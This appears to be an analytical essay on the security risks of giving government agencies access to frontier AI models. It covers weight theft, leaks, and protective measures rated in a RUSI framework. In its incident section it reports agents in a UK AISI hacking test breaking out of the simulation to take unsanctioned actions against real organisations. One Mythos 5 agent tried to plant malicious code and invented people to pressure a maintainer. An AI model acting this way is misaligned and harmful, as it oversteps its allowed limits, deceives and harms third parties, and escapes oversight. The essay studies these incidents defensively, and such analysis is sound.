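The NSA has lost control of a powerful hacking tool before. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a Windows exploit stolen from the agency. A month later, the WannaCry attack used it to lock the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack. Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry had disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England. In June 2017 another attack, NotPetya, used the same exploit and caused about $10 billion in damage, by a White House estimate.

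The public still does not know how the Shadow Brokers got the tool. In 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had been taking secret files home for about 20 years. Prosecutors never charged him with passing them to anyone, but his case shows that security clearances and guarded buildings do not always stop insiders from removing secrets.

A frontier model is harder to steal and use than EternalBlue, a small program that ran on an ordinary computer, because the model's weights take up far more space and need expensive chips to run. Those requirements would stop most criminals, but not a government. Size also offers limited protection, since OpenAI's o3 reportedly arrived at Los Alamos in a few briefcases. If the agency only has remote access, its computers contain no weights to steal, and the developer can cancel a stolen login.

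In other ways a stolen model would be worse. EternalBlue became less useful as people installed Microsoft's fix, but no software update could disable a stolen copy of Mythos. The thief could fine-tune it or keep using it to find new flaws. Its value would fall only as defenders got better tools and newer models overtook it.

The NSA was also keeping EternalBlue secret, whereas a developer always has its own copy of a model it supplies, so a spy could try to steal the model from the company instead. In 2025 US prosecutors accused a former Google employee of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. Government custody creates another target, and how much this raises the risk of theft depends on how well the agency guards the weights compared with the developer.

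### Leaks and accidents so far

The best-documented unauthorised use of a restricted frontier model came through a company. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a small group from a private online forum gained access to it. Fortune (2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used leaked information about the company's past practices to guess the model's location. The group still had access two weeks later, when Bloomberg first reported the breach. A person familiar with the group said it had not used the model for hacking.

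Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, but had not confirmed the report at that point. The evidence is still strong, because the source gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic found no evidence that the incident had affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

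Model weights have also leaked. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Meta could have cut off researchers who used the model through a login, but it had no way to recall copies of the weights.

Outsiders may also pose as approved users. Cynthia Kaiser, a former official in the FBI's cyber division, said hackers already buy American identities to get access to restricted models, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*.

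Capable agents can also do damage when no thief or spy is involved. In July 2026, UK AISI ran a simulated hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access so that it could see what the models could do at their best. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the simulation and took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of these actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

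In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people to pressure one of the project's volunteers into accepting the code, but the volunteer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The activity began on 25 July, and the institute's security team noticed it on 28 July, when data left a test system in an unusual way. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. Nobody had been watching the test live, and the institute admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Some instructions were faulty and made the task look impossible without breaking the rules, but the agents sometimes misbehaved even when the instructions were correct.

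Outside testers hired by a developer have had similar accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models without cyber safeguards got into other organisations' real systems. All four happened in tests built by the same evaluation partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

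One of those incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The company then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious. On a classified network, the developer could not read the logs, so the agency would have to find a similar accident itself.

An agent on a properly isolated classified network cannot contact a stranger on the internet, so an accident like UK AISI's would be much less likely there. The agent could still damage the network or reach secret files that its user was not cleared to see.

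Deliberate misuse may be harder to notice on a classified network. Anthropic has caught a criminal using Claude against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. A corrupt official using an unrestricted model on a classified network would have to get past the agency's monitoring but not the company's.

### Protective measures and their costs

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is the most detailed guide to these protections. It rates how much each kind of access could contribute to theft, tampering, misuse and other risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops and interviews involving 39 experts in all. Google supported the project.

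Hurel and colleagues rate questioning a model as one of the safest kinds of access overall, although a patient attacker can still look for jailbreaks or train a copy on its answers. Reading the weights carries a high risk of theft and accidental exposure. The ability to change the model is the most dangerous kind of access, because someone could remove its safeguards or plant a hidden fault that affects every later user. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and some of the threats are still theoretical.

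The table gives the main protections they recommend. The costs are partly theirs and partly follow from the cases above.

| Measure | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Access through an interface, with the weights kept by the developer | Theft of the weights; the developer can cut off a stolen login | The developer may be able to see secret questions, and can withdraw the model |
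| Isolated rooms or machines that nothing can leave | Copying of the weights, and accidents on the internet | Tests may miss what a model can do with online tools; updates take longer |
| Vetted staff | Spies and careless users | Vetting takes time and may exclude good specialists, especially foreign ones |
| Logs that someone reviews | Misuse and accidents, if the reviewer is quick enough | The logs contain secrets and dangerous answers, so they need protection too |
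| Access that expires automatically | Forgotten accounts that an attacker could take over | Testers may run out of time to repeat a test or follow up a surprise |

Some of these measures conflict with realistic testing. UK AISI allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. Since the accident, it has been building finer controls into its simulated networks so that an agent can fetch the tools it needs without contacting strangers. It has also been adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. These changes will take staff time and may occasionally block something harmless, but they should preserve most of the test's realism.

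Hurel and colleagues left government regulators and law enforcement out of their study, so their advice applies only partly to CAISI or the NSA. Passwords, isolated machines and expiry dates work in much the same way for any user, but contractual protections are harder to apply to government agencies. Hurel and colleagues suggest that a developer assess an evaluator's security before granting access, and require the evaluator to report breaches and destroy data afterwards. A developer can refuse to work with a small testing firm that won't agree to this, but it has much less power over an intelligence agency, which would be unlikely to let a company inspect its classified networks and might classify the news of a breach.

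Government agencies also have protections that most testing firms lack, such as guarded buildings, security-cleared staff and their own counterintelligence officers, but they attract the world's most skilled spies. The RUSI ratings can't show whether the protections outweigh that added risk, and no agency has published enough about its security to compare it fairly with the developers'.

### When access lowers the total risk

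Each additional organisation that holds a model adds to the risk of a leak, even if all of them are careful. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that each had a 2% chance of losing control of the model in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year would be 2% with one organisation and about 18% with ten. It is therefore safer for agencies to share one well-guarded installation than to run ten of their own.

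Government access may account for only a small share of the danger when many others already have the model. Anthropic had already given Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, so one more careful user would have added little risk. A government would add more if it received an internal model that nobody else outside the developer had, or if it held the weights when everyone else had only remote access.

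A leak does less additional harm if anyone can soon download a model that is just as good. If an equally capable open-weight model appears six months after a theft, the thief gains a six-month advantage. For hacking, that period may be fairly short. In June 2026 more than 100 security specialists told the US government in a letter that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones. The letter is weak evidence that an open-weight equal to Mythos was close, because they wrote it to urge the government to lift the export controls, and because models still differ a great deal in writing exploits.

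If open-weight models catch up quickly, the case for giving defenders early access to the best closed models becomes stronger. Defenders would have only a few months to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar tools, and a repaired flaw stays repaired. But this benefit depends on disclosure. If an agency finds flaws and keeps them secret to use for spying, everyone else is still exposed when the open-weight models arrive.

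The benefits are different in biology and nuclear weapons, because a software update can't remove those dangers. Government testing can improve the safeguards on closed models, but anyone with the weights of an open model can train its refusals away. If testers learn early that models are becoming dangerous in biology, the government gains some time to prepare, for example by tightening checks on orders for synthetic DNA or improving its stocks of vaccines. Building a nuclear weapon also requires uranium or plutonium, which no model can supply, so protecting that material remains useful even if the knowledge spreads.

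Access for testing probably lowers the total risk when a small team works through an interface, someone watches the runs live, and the developer learns enough from the results to fix its safeguards. The nuclear classifier and the repairs to Claude's classifiers are good evidence of the benefits, and the accident at UK AISI shows that live monitoring is worthwhile.

The case for giving many offices their own copies of a helpful-only model is much weaker. The extra copies would create more opportunities for theft and misuse, and few of the offices would need the kinds of help that the safeguards block.
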